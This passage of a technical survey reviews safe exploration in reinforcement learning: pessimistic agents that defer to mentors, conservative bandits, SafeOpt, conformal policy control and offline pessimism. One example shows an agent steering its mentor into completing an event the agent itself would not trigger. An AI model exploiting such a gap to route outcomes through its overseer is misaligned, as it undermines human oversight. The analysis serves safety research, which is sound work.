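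The more pessimistic doctor may still ask a mentor. Y is 0.5, so if the doctor draws the good model and a mentor-model that always uses B, X exceeds Y by 0.3. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the doctor asks with probability 0.15. If the doctor draws the fair model, the probability is 0.05, and with the fatal model, the doctor doesn't ask. A doctor who is sure that the mentor would use B therefore asks in 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 10.5% of rounds. If the mentor does use B and the clinic stays open, this rules out the fatal model. B's worst-case value then rises to 0.6, and the doctor uses B from then on without help.

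A mentor who only uses A would never provide this evidence, so the doctor would be as cautious as the mentor and stay with A even if B were good.

### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. The first two hold with probability 1:

- In the limit, the value of the pessimistic policy is at least the value of the mentor's policy.
- The probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.
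- For any event E in a specified complexity class, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time goes to zero as β approaches 1.

The first result depends on the fact that a model keeps its weight only if it comes to predict correctly what the agent actually experiences. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model never approach zero, so the agent would keep drawing this pair and finding that the mentor could do better. It would then ask often enough to watch the mentor for long stretches, and all its top-ranked models would come to predict the results correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would therefore rise towards its true value. Because the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, the mentor's advantage could not last.

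Once that advantage is gone, X rarely exceeds Y by enough to make the agent ask. The agent could still ask because Y = 0, but only finitely many times. Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive number, so the agent eventually learns from experience that at least one policy has positive value. This explains the second result.

For each event E, the proof of the third result constructs a pessimistic twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. In the doctor's example, the fatal model is the twin of both the good and the fair models for the event "someone uses B". Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. As long as the agent keeps the twin in its set of models, any action that would cause E has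 a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either prefers another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

The twin could drop out of the set if the weight of the true model fell, for example after a run of misleading observations. Such falls are unlikely. The probability that the weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If μ(m_E) is the twin's prior weight, it follows that

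P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / μ(m_E)

If the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, the formula gives a guarantee of 99% when β is 0.99999 and no guarantee when β is 0.999.

The complexity class limits the guarantee to events E that a program can detect from the history, within time and memory limits that the designers choose. The agent's set contains every model that a program can run within similar limits, so it includes the twin. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. The guarantee covers disasters that nobody can recognise at the time, provided they are simple enough to check in principle.

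### Where the guarantees stop

The bound applies to each event separately. It doesn't imply that a single β makes the agent safe from all unprecedented events at once, since some twins have much lower prior weights than others. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike. A sufficiently pessimistic medical agent would probably not be the first to cause a fatal side effect or to use a new cure.

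All three results assume that the true environment is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can weaken this assumption by including every environment that a program can simulate, but the agent then has infinitely many models to weigh. If the true environment is not among the models, the top-ranked models may never learn to predict correctly, and the safety proof no longer applies because it pairs the true model with a twin. Infra-Bayesian agents were designed for this problem, called misspecification.

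The theorem does not assume that the mentor is safe, but since the mentor may still cause E, the theorem is of little use without that assumption. Cohen and Hutter argue that trusting a mentor to act is easier than trusting one to supervise. A person might fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, yet never carry it out by accident because it is so complicated.

Another of their examples shows that even a trustworthy mentor may not be enough to ensure safety. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½. At any β, the agent learns to favour heads. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased. E would be unlikely with the mentor alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent. By the safety theorem, an agent with β close to 1 almost never makes the choice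 that completes E. The mentor therefore nearly always makes it, by an ordinary coin toss, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty. The theorem covers only the choice that completes an event, so an agent can lead a mentor into situations that the mentor would seldom have reached alone. E is harmless here, and the agent gets more reward, but the theorem would allow the same pattern with a harmful event.

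The agent is also impractical because, according to Cohen and Hutter, it is tractable only with very simple sets of models. Their first two results describe the agent's behavior as time goes to infinity, so they do not quantify how much reward it loses or how often it asks the mentor over any finite period.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had already obtained such numbers in 2019 by restricting the problem. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. One hypothesis is true, and each describes both the environment and an advisor, who plays the mentor's role. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε.

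The agent uses Thompson sampling but keeps each hypothesis it draws for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether there is even one hypothesis it has not discarded under which the advisor would never take that action. If there is, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise it acts alone. The agent updates the weights of the hypotheses as it observes the advisor and the environment, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

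This agent competes with the best policy, whereas Cohen and Hutter guarantee only the mentor's level of performance. The difference comes from Kosoy's assumption that the advisor takes only safe actions. If a cautious doctor uses B on even a few patients, B must be safe, and the agent can then find out for itself whether B is better than A, even if the doctor doesn't know.

With a discount factor γ, the agent effectively plans over h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that its regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, these terms are 1,000 and 10. But the worst-case regret bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, so even if all other constants were 1, the bound would be informative only for horizons above a trillion rounds. The result proves that an agent can learn to avoid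 traps with little help, but the bound is too loose to predict how much help a real system would need.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

A real agent seldom sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't learn from a mentor one state at a time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states by assuming that the mentor's advice in one state carries over to similar states. Taking the mentor's action for state s′ in state s adds at most L · ‖s − s′‖ to the risk, where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states and L is a constant. The paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably have similar risks of cancer.

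Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It acts on a prediction only if, within a distance r of its current state, there is a state where it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The agent is cautious because it treats distance from past advice as a sign of danger. It doesn't keep a set of models or calculate a worst case.

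The proof first ignores reward and considers only catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had introduced this narrower problem. Each wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most L · r to the risk, so the total added risk is at most L · r times the expected number of wrong predictions. Plaut and colleagues choose r so that this total goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. A low average risk per round would not be enough, because a small risk in each of a million rounds can make a catastrophe almost certain.

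They then show that any algorithm that has this property in general also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. Regret comes partly from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's current state, and partly from having reached worse states than the mentor would have. Limiting the total risk of irreversible errors controls the second part. Ordinary regret bounds leave this part out when they compare the agent and mentor only in the states the agent visits.

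Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 32,000 if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. With n = 10, the agent could need help in more than half of the rounds. The bound is high because the agent has to collect advice throughout the space of states, which grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

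They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to calculate distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and current machine learning systems can't do that reliably. An agent that mistook a dangerous new state for a familiar one would act without asking its mentor.

### Faster learning, and learning without a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies the same general environments as Cohen and Hutter and adds a regret rate, which their results lacked. Its agent is a pessimistic version of AIXI (an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments) that can defer to one or more mentors. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations in which it can't rule out low ones. Its regret against the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for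 a million rounds, ignoring constants. Only a mentor can trigger a simple event that has never happened before. The agent is still an idealisation, so the problem of computation remains.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes keeping a learning agent's behavior close to that of a pessimistic imitator that asks for help, but this imitator is also computationally intractable.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a bandit problem in which a single action can cause unlimited loss and the agent has no mentor but may abstain. The average regret per round of its cautious algorithm goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs. This result is consistent with Kosoy's pair of environments, which has no option that is safe in both. Assuming a fixed distribution also excludes problems in which the agent's actions change the situations it meets later, such as moving a robot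 through a building.

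## Exploring within a safety limit

Many agents have no mentor, and an agent that abstains learns nothing about the action it avoided. Designers more often have a baseline policy (an existing policy that performs acceptably) and some idea of how much loss they could tolerate while looking for a better one. Safe exploration means exploring under an explicit limit on harm or lost reward. Unlike a maxmin agent, an agent with such a limit can accept a trial that lowers its worst case, as long as the loss stays within the limit.

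Researchers have set safety limits on the total reward an agent may lose, the actions it may try, and how often a new policy may cause harm.

### A budget of lost reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. In their version of the bandit problem, one action is the baseline, with average reward μ₀, and the designer chooses a fraction α. After every round t, the agent's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The amount by which it exceeds this minimum is the agent's budget:

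budget = Σ μ(a) over the actions taken − (1 − α)μ₀t

Playing the baseline for one round adds αμ₀ to the budget. Playing a worse action reduces the budget if that action's average reward is below (1 − α)μ₀.

Suppose the baseline is treatment A, with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The minimum then rises by 0.45 per patient, so each patient given A adds 0.05 to the budget. The worse a new treatment could turn out, the less often the doctor may try it.

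| Lowest possible success rate of the new treatment | Cost of one trial | Patients on A needed to pay for it | Share of patients who may get the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.45 or more | none | 0 | all |

Treatment B works for at least 30% of patients, so the doctor may give it to one patient in four. A nine-patient trial of B then takes 36 patients, 27 of whom get A. If the doctor draws the right conclusion and uses the better treatment for the other 64, the expected total is 48.2 successes if B is poor and 71.9 if B is good. Without the limit, the doctor could run the trial on the first nine patients and expect 80 successes if B is good. The limit therefore lowers the expected total by about eight successes if B is good, but the doctor still does far better than the maxmin doctor, who expects 50 in either case.

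The value of α determines how close the doctor comes to maxmin. With α = 0.01, the doctor could try B only twice in 100 patients. With α = 0, using A adds nothing to the budget, so the doctor could start using B only if it were certain to work for at least half of all patients. A maxmin doctor applies essentially the same test.

An agent that does not know the possible success rates has to estimate them. In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

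1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound on each action's average reward.
2. It picks the action with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as UCB does.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after taking the candidate if every action were only as good as its lower bound.
4. It takes the candidate if this budget is zero or more, and otherwise takes the baseline.

The agent uses optimistic estimates to choose an action to try, then checks that action against the safety limit using pessimistic ones. Its lower bound for an untested action starts at 0, because Wu and colleagues assume only that average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Good results raise the bound, and the agent then applies the new bound to its earlier trials too. If the doctor rules out the 30% rate after nine trials, each trial counts as 0.8 instead of 0.3. The budget grows by 4.5 at once, and the doctor can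 use B from then on.

### What the budget costs in regret

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the agent stays above the minimum in every round and its regret over n rounds is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and L grows logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the limit. A simpler method would take only the baseline until the budget could cover all the losses UCB might cause, and then run UCB. Its worst-case regret is larger than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the doctor's case. For one alternative and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB's regret is about 1,000, the simpler method's is 20,000 and Conservative UCB's is 1,020.

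Wu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the extra regret of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the agent has to meet the minimum only in the last round. The extra regret is often smaller, however. If the baseline is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse, the agent soon discards them and loses little by using the baseline. Not knowing μ₀ in advance does not change the order of the regret. If an adversary chooses the rewards of the other actions, the proven bound on the extra regret grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce it.

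They also ran simulations with a baseline of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of UCB. An algorithm that had to meet the minimum only in the last round did better because it could explore early, but it fell below the minimum in early rounds.

Because the limit applies to expected reward, it does not rule out rare disasters. Suppose an agent in the trap bandit knows which arm is safe and uses it as a baseline worth 0.3 per round. With α = 0.1, the budget grows by 0.03 per round. The other arm could be worth −9.3 on average, so a pull would use up 9.57 of the budget, and the limit would allow one about every 320 rounds. Each pull would carry a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is more than 3,000 rounds of baseline reward. Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because they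 assume that rewards rarely fall far from their average.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the agent actually receives, which suits fields such as health care and investment. It assumes that the baseline pays a known, constant amount, so the agent can always rebuild its budget by returning to the baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes a variant that checks the budget only at fixed checkpoints, so the agent can run a deficit between them.

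*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to problems where the best action depends on the situation, such as which customer is visiting a website. A company usually knows how well its current strategy performs, but the paper points out that data from that strategy may reveal the effects of only some features of the available actions. A long record therefore helps the agent calculate its minimum but provides little information about the alternatives.

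### Budgets when actions have lasting effects

In a bandit problem, a failed trial does not make the baseline any worse. In general reinforcement learning, an action also changes the agent's state. For example, a warehouse manager who orders too little this month starts the next with empty shelves, and returning to the usual ordering policy may not make up the loss at once. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) give this as the reason that running the baseline may not immediately add to the budget.

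Performing nearly as well as the baseline is also harder to define. Garcelon and colleagues compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent has used with the expected reward of the baseline over the same period. They reject a limit on the reward actually received because even the best policy could break it through bad luck. Comparing long-run average rewards would ignore losses the agent incurs while moving between states. Averaging over every way the learning process could have gone would solve both problems, but the agent sees only one run and cannot estimate that average accurately.

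Their algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a set of models that fit the data. It finds the policy that does best under the most favourable model, then evaluates it and all earlier policies under the least favourable ones. In simplified form, it uses the new policy if

Σ (T_j · g_j − s_j) ≥ (1 − α)(T · g_b + s_b)

Here T_j is the number of steps the agent uses policy j, g_j is its lowest long-run average reward under any remaining model, and s_j is an allowance for starting in a bad state. T is the total number of steps, and g_b and s_b are the corresponding values for the baseline, which the algorithm assumes are known. If the policy fails this test, the agent runs the baseline instead. Each change of policy uses up some of the budget through s_j, even if the new policy is good.

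Regret still grows as √T, as it does without the limit. However, the agent may have to follow the baseline for up to about √T steps, whereas in a bandit problem this number hardly grows with time. The proof assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, and its bound depends on the longest average time this can take. A trap makes that time infinite, so the guarantee does not cover environments with traps.

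Garcelon and colleagues simulated a warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. In runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the limit. The same algorithm without a budget broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, most often when α was small.

CUCRL2 needs a model of the environment. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) looks for a method that works without one by estimating a policy's reward from data that other policies collected. It also distinguishes conservative exploration from constrained reinforcement learning, which limits what the final policy may do, often through a signal unrelated to reward, such as energy use.

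A budget also allows an agent to build up a surplus and then perform very badly for a while. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) rules this out by requiring that expected reward not fall much below the baseline's in any episode. The agent can no longer use an earlier surplus to explore, but it can randomise. A doctor who gives each patient B with probability ¼ and A otherwise has an expected success rate of at least 0.45 for every patient, and doesn't need to treat anyone with A first.

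### A safe set that grows outward

Some failures are too serious to offset with earlier successes. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, require the average result of every action the agent tries to be at or above a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with at least one action known to be safe and assumes that similar actions have similar results. The average result may change by at most L for each unit of distance between two actions. If ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound for a safe action x, and d(x, x′) is the distance from x to another action x′, then x′ is also safe if

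ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose a doctor wants to find the best dose of a drug. A dose of 10 mg works for 50% of patients, the success rate must not fall below 40%, and the doctor believes that the rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per milligram. Every dose from 8 to 12 mg is then safe. If the doctor tries 12 mg and finds that it works for 60% of patients, every dose up to 16 mg is safe. In practice the doctor can only estimate these rates, so the range of doses known to be safe grows more slowly. If the results for 10 mg guarantee only that the rate is at least 45%, the range is 9 to 11 mg.

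Within the safe set, SafeOpt chooses among actions that could be the best and actions whose results could enlarge the set, and tries the one with the most uncertain result. A maxmin doctor would instead stay at 10 mg, because the success rate there is at least 50%, while at 12 mg it could be as low as 40%. Both doctors calculate worst cases, but the SafeOpt doctor uses them only to check that a dose meets the limit.

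Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after a finite number of trials it finds an action close to the best one it can safely reach. They tested it on movie recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation for patients recovering from injuries. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used the method to tune the controller of a small helicopter with four rotors, starting from settings known to be safe.

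The guarantee does not cover the best action overall. Suppose the success rate is below 40% for doses between 18 and 22 mg, but reaches 80% at 30 mg. A tested dose's success rate can exceed 40% by at most 5 points for each milligram between it and the nearest unsafe dose, so the calculated safe range always ends before the unsafe doses begin. The doctor will therefore keep using a lower dose, even though 30 mg is also safe and much better. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm could establish that such an action is safe under the same assumptions. The doctor would need a second safe starting point, such as another hospital's results for 30 mg.

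### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

If the success rate falls faster than the doctor assumes, the method can fail without warning. Suppose it falls by 10 points per milligram above 12 mg. After testing 12 mg, the doctor still considers 16 mg safe, but it works for only 20% of patients. The doctor can't see this from the earlier results, which all come from doses of 12 mg or below. Assuming a much faster change would be safer but would slow the search. If the doctor assumed 20 points per milligram, testing 10 mg would establish only doses from 9.5 to 10.5 mg as safe.

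SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a second smoothness assumption, an upper limit on the function's norm (a measure of its complexity). *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies this assumption as a central obstacle to using these algorithms in practice. Some implementations had also replaced the theoretical confidence bounds with rules of thumb, which removed the safety guarantee. The paper restores the proper bounds and proposes an alternative, LoSBO, which needs only limits on the noise and on how fast the function can change. In its experiments, LoSBO was safe and outperformed existing methods on several classes of functions.

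Later work still needs assumptions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an incorrect limit on the norm led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on such a limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the limit from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. It notes that the rate of change LoSBO requires is also unknown and about as hard to estimate. Any such estimate needs some assumption about how the untested region resembles the tested one, because data from safe doses alone cannot rule out a sudden drop at higher doses.

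### Calibrating on a safe policy's data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids assumptions about how results vary between actions. It starts with a safe policy, the records that policy has produced, and an untested new policy optimised for reward. The designer sets r, the highest acceptable average loss, such as the share of patients who suffer a side effect. The method then finds a mixture of the two policies that is as close to the new one as the records allow.

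It does this by capping how much more often than the safe policy the agent may choose an action. If π₀(a) and π₁(a) are the probabilities that the safe and new policies give to action a, the controlled policy chooses a with a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), c · π₀(a))

where c is the cap. Suppose a clinic has been giving A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, while the new policy would give B to 80%.

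| Cap c | Share of patients given B |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% (safe policy) |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 80% (new policy) |

The clinic can estimate the side effects at each cap from its own records alone. If a candidate policy would give B to 30% of patients instead of 10%, each past patient on B counts as three patients and each past patient on A counts as 7/9 of a patient. This works because the clinic knows exactly how the choice of treatments would change, even though it does not know how safe each treatment is.

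Choosing the highest cap with an estimated loss below r would favour caps whose risk the records happen to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues therefore add an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight. They start with a very low cap and raise it until the adjusted estimate exceeds r, then use the last cap before that.

Suppose side effects occur in 2% of patients on A and 10% of those on B, and r is 5%. If the clinic knew these rates exactly, it could give B to 37.5% of patients. If it has only records that match these rates, it may give B to 30% with 500 records, 34% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000. The imaginary record represents the worst case, but its influence shrinks as real records accumulate. Under a maxmin rule, by contrast, a bad model keeps its full influence as long as it stays in the set.

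For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the controlled policy is at most

r + max(r, 1 − r) · ε

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the cap depends on any single record. If r is 5% and ε is 0.01, the bound is just under 6%. The safe policy's true average loss must be at most r, and the kinds of cases the agent faces must stay the same. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to calculate after several rounds of updates, so the experiments use approximations.

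Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average. If a group made up a tenth of all patients, a policy could harm half of that group and nobody else and still meet a 5% limit. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case.

The cap also limits the KL divergence between the controlled and safe policies. Many other methods limit or penalise such a distance directly, but designers must find by trial and error which distance gives an acceptable failure rate. Here, designers choose the failure rate and the method uses the records to determine the distance.

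### How the method performed

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of problem:

- **Choosing training data.** An agent selected examples from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and health care use, with a limit of 20% on selections that broke an artificial constraint. It stayed within the limit while its prediction errors fell, in some cases to below those of an agent without a limit.
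- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, the designer's limit determined this share, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit at all.
- **Optimising a mathematical function.** With a limit of 40%, the controlled agent stayed well below it at all three settings of a standard search method, while the uncontrolled method exceeded it. The rewards were similar or slightly better with control.

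A fourth experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method for selecting which of a language model's claims to keep. The method held the share of false claims at or below the chosen limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

The improvements in the design task are plausible because an invalid proposal uses up a test that could have gone to a valid one. They are weaker evidence about exploration when failures cause harm. None of the policy-control experiments involved real harm, and a limit that allows 60% of attempts to fail would be useless for most medical treatments.

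The method also depends on the safe policy having tried the action. If a clinic has never given B, then π₀(B) is 0 and the controlled policy never uses B, whatever the cap. If the clinic has given B very rarely, the controlled policy can use it only a little. Suppose the clinic gave B to one patient in 1,000 and that patient had no side effects. With r = 5% and a 2% rate of side effects for A, B's share could rise to only about 3%, because the imaginary record counts as much as the single real one.

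## Changing a policy only where the data support it

Sometimes an agent can't run new trials. A hospital may have years of records but no permission to experiment, or a company may need to improve a program that thousands of devices already run. The agent must then learn a new policy from logs of an earlier one, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. Because it can't test actions while learning, it finds out that an action is worse than it looked only after someone has put the new policy to use.

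Suppose that in the logs, treatment A succeeded half the time and B succeeded in 4 of 5 trials. An agent that picks the highest average would give B to everyone. But a treatment that works for only 30% of patients has a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 4 of 5 trials. If the logs contain 20 such treatments, each tried five times, there is a 46% chance that at least one does this well.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation, because the same random errors affect both the estimates and the choice based on them. Averages over fewer records vary more, so picking the highest average favours rarely tried actions.

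One remedy is to score each action by a lower confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound for n trials:

lower bound = observed rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The bound exceeds the true rate with probability at most δ. The table uses δ = 0.05 and compares B's bound with A's known rate of 0.5.

| Logged trials of B | Successes | Lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | A |
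| 10 | 8 | 0.41 | A |
| 15 | 12 | 0.48 | A |
| 20 | 16 | 0.53 | B |
| 100 | 80 | 0.68 | B |

At a success rate of 80%, the agent needs about 17 trials before it prefers B. Hoeffding's bound is loose, but an exact binomial calculation for 4 successes in 5 trials gives a lower bound of 0.34, so the agent would still prefer A. If the bounds for 20 treatments must all hold at once with 95% confidence, each must use δ = 0.0025, and the number of trials doubles to about 34.

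Unlike the earlier calculations, this one allows B's success rate to be something other than 30% or 80%. A doctor who was sure that the rate was one of those two, and initially thought them equally likely, would be 94% confident in the 80% rate after 4 successes in 5, and would choose B.

### When pessimism does well

Jin and colleagues extend the lower bound to problems with several steps. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards, scoring action a in state s as

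Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated average of V(next state) − Γ(s, a)

Here V(s) is the highest score available in state s, and Γ is a penalty for uncertainty. The method subtracts a term similar to the one UCB adds to encourage exploration. In a version for finitely many states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the logs contain that action in that state. Penalties also lower the scores of earlier actions. If a clinic often refers patients to a specialist whose treatments have few records, the referral gets a low score even though it is well documented.

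The guarantee is easiest to see for a single step. Let U(a) be the true expected reward of action a, and let L(a) be its estimate minus Γ(a). Suppose that every estimate is within Γ(a) of the truth. If a* is the best action and â is the one with the highest L, then

U(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ U(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because the agent chose â. The third holds because the estimate for a* is at most Γ(a*) below the true value, and the agent subtracts another Γ(a*) from it. The agent's loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poorly the logs cover the other actions. With 500 logged trials of B, a two-sided 95% interval extends about 0.06 on each side of the estimate, so if B is the best treatment, the loss is at most about 0.12.

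For decisions made over several steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. In the linear models they study, the loss shrinks as 1/√K for K logged episodes if the logs cover that path well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that need good data on every policy. A pessimistic agent can do nearly as well as any single policy that the logs cover well, even if that policy isn't the best overall.

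Pessimism can't supply missing data. If the logs contain no trials of B, they look the same whether B works for 30% or 80% of patients, so any algorithm must make the same choice in both cases. For linear models, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high. It can therefore inherit a certainty trap. If an earlier doctor gave up on B after one unlucky failure, the logs contain that failure but no later trials that could correct it.

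The theorem also requires the logs to come from the environment that the new policy will face, and the recorded state to include everything that affected both the choice and the result. Suppose doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked strong, and the logs don't record how patients looked. B's success rate in the logs would then be higher than the average patient's chance of success with B, and a thousand more records of the same kind would shrink the penalty without correcting the estimate.

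### Penalising values without counting

Counting records is hard when an agent almost never sees the same state twice. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common strategies for this case, which are to hold the policy close to actions in the data or to lower the estimated values of actions the data don't support. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses the latter. It trains a value function Q to minimise

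α · (average Q under the new policy − average Q under the logged policy) + ½ · average squared prediction error

The first term lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours more than the logged policy did, and α sets its strength. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the new policy is at most its true value with high probability. The estimates for individual actions may still be too high. They also show that the method amounts to maximising estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from the logged policy. In a problem with one step, the penalty is

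α · Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)

where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the new and logged policies give to action a.

Suppose the doctor's logs contain 95 patients on A and the 5 on B. The method then gives the following policies.

| α | Share of patients given B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.02 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 76% |
| 0.0075 or less | 100% |

For a fixed α, the result depends on B's share of the logs, not the number of trials. Five trials of B in 100 records lead to the same policy as 500 in 10,000, although the larger sample would easily justify using B for everyone. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a lower bound falls as data accumulate, so a designer must reduce α for the agent to use that evidence. Methods that penalise a policy's distance from an earlier one regardless of the evidence have the same weakness.

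Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the new policy can perform than the logged one. In their experiments, the method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods, with the clearest gains on logs that mixed good and bad policies. In the largest simulated mazes, it scored about 15, while every other method scored 0. But in one task with a robotic hand, imitating the logs scored 57, while the better version of conservative Q-learning scored 40.

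### Planning against a set of models

A robust Markov decision process applies maxmin to logged data directly. Instead of one estimate of where each action leads, the agent keeps every set of transition probabilities within some distance of the estimate. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π, min over m in M, of ρ(π, m)

where ρ(π, m) is the return of policy π under model m. If M contains the true model, the agent earns at least this worst-case return.

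In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), the allowed distance for an action with n records is

√((2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The distance adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, 12 records therefore rule out nothing, and the agent needs about 5,000 records of a single action in a single state to bring the distance down to 0.1.

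In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) tested such an agent on a grid of 25 cells, with a reward in the far corner. The agent stayed near the centre, where the logs had the most data, and ignored the goal. This resembles the maxmin doctor's refusal to try B, except that here even the existing policy reached the goal often enough to outperform the agent.

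Many offline methods are closer to this rule than they appear. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that common pessimistic methods correspond to robust MDPs with particular sets of models, or to softer versions if they subtract an uncertainty penalty.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case improvement

An agent with a baseline policy can ask for something different from a high worst-case reward. Petrik and colleagues maximise the worst-case improvement over the baseline π₀:

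max over π, min over m in M, of [ ρ(π, m) − ρ(π₀, m) ]

The baseline always scores 0, so the chosen policy never scores below 0. If M contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

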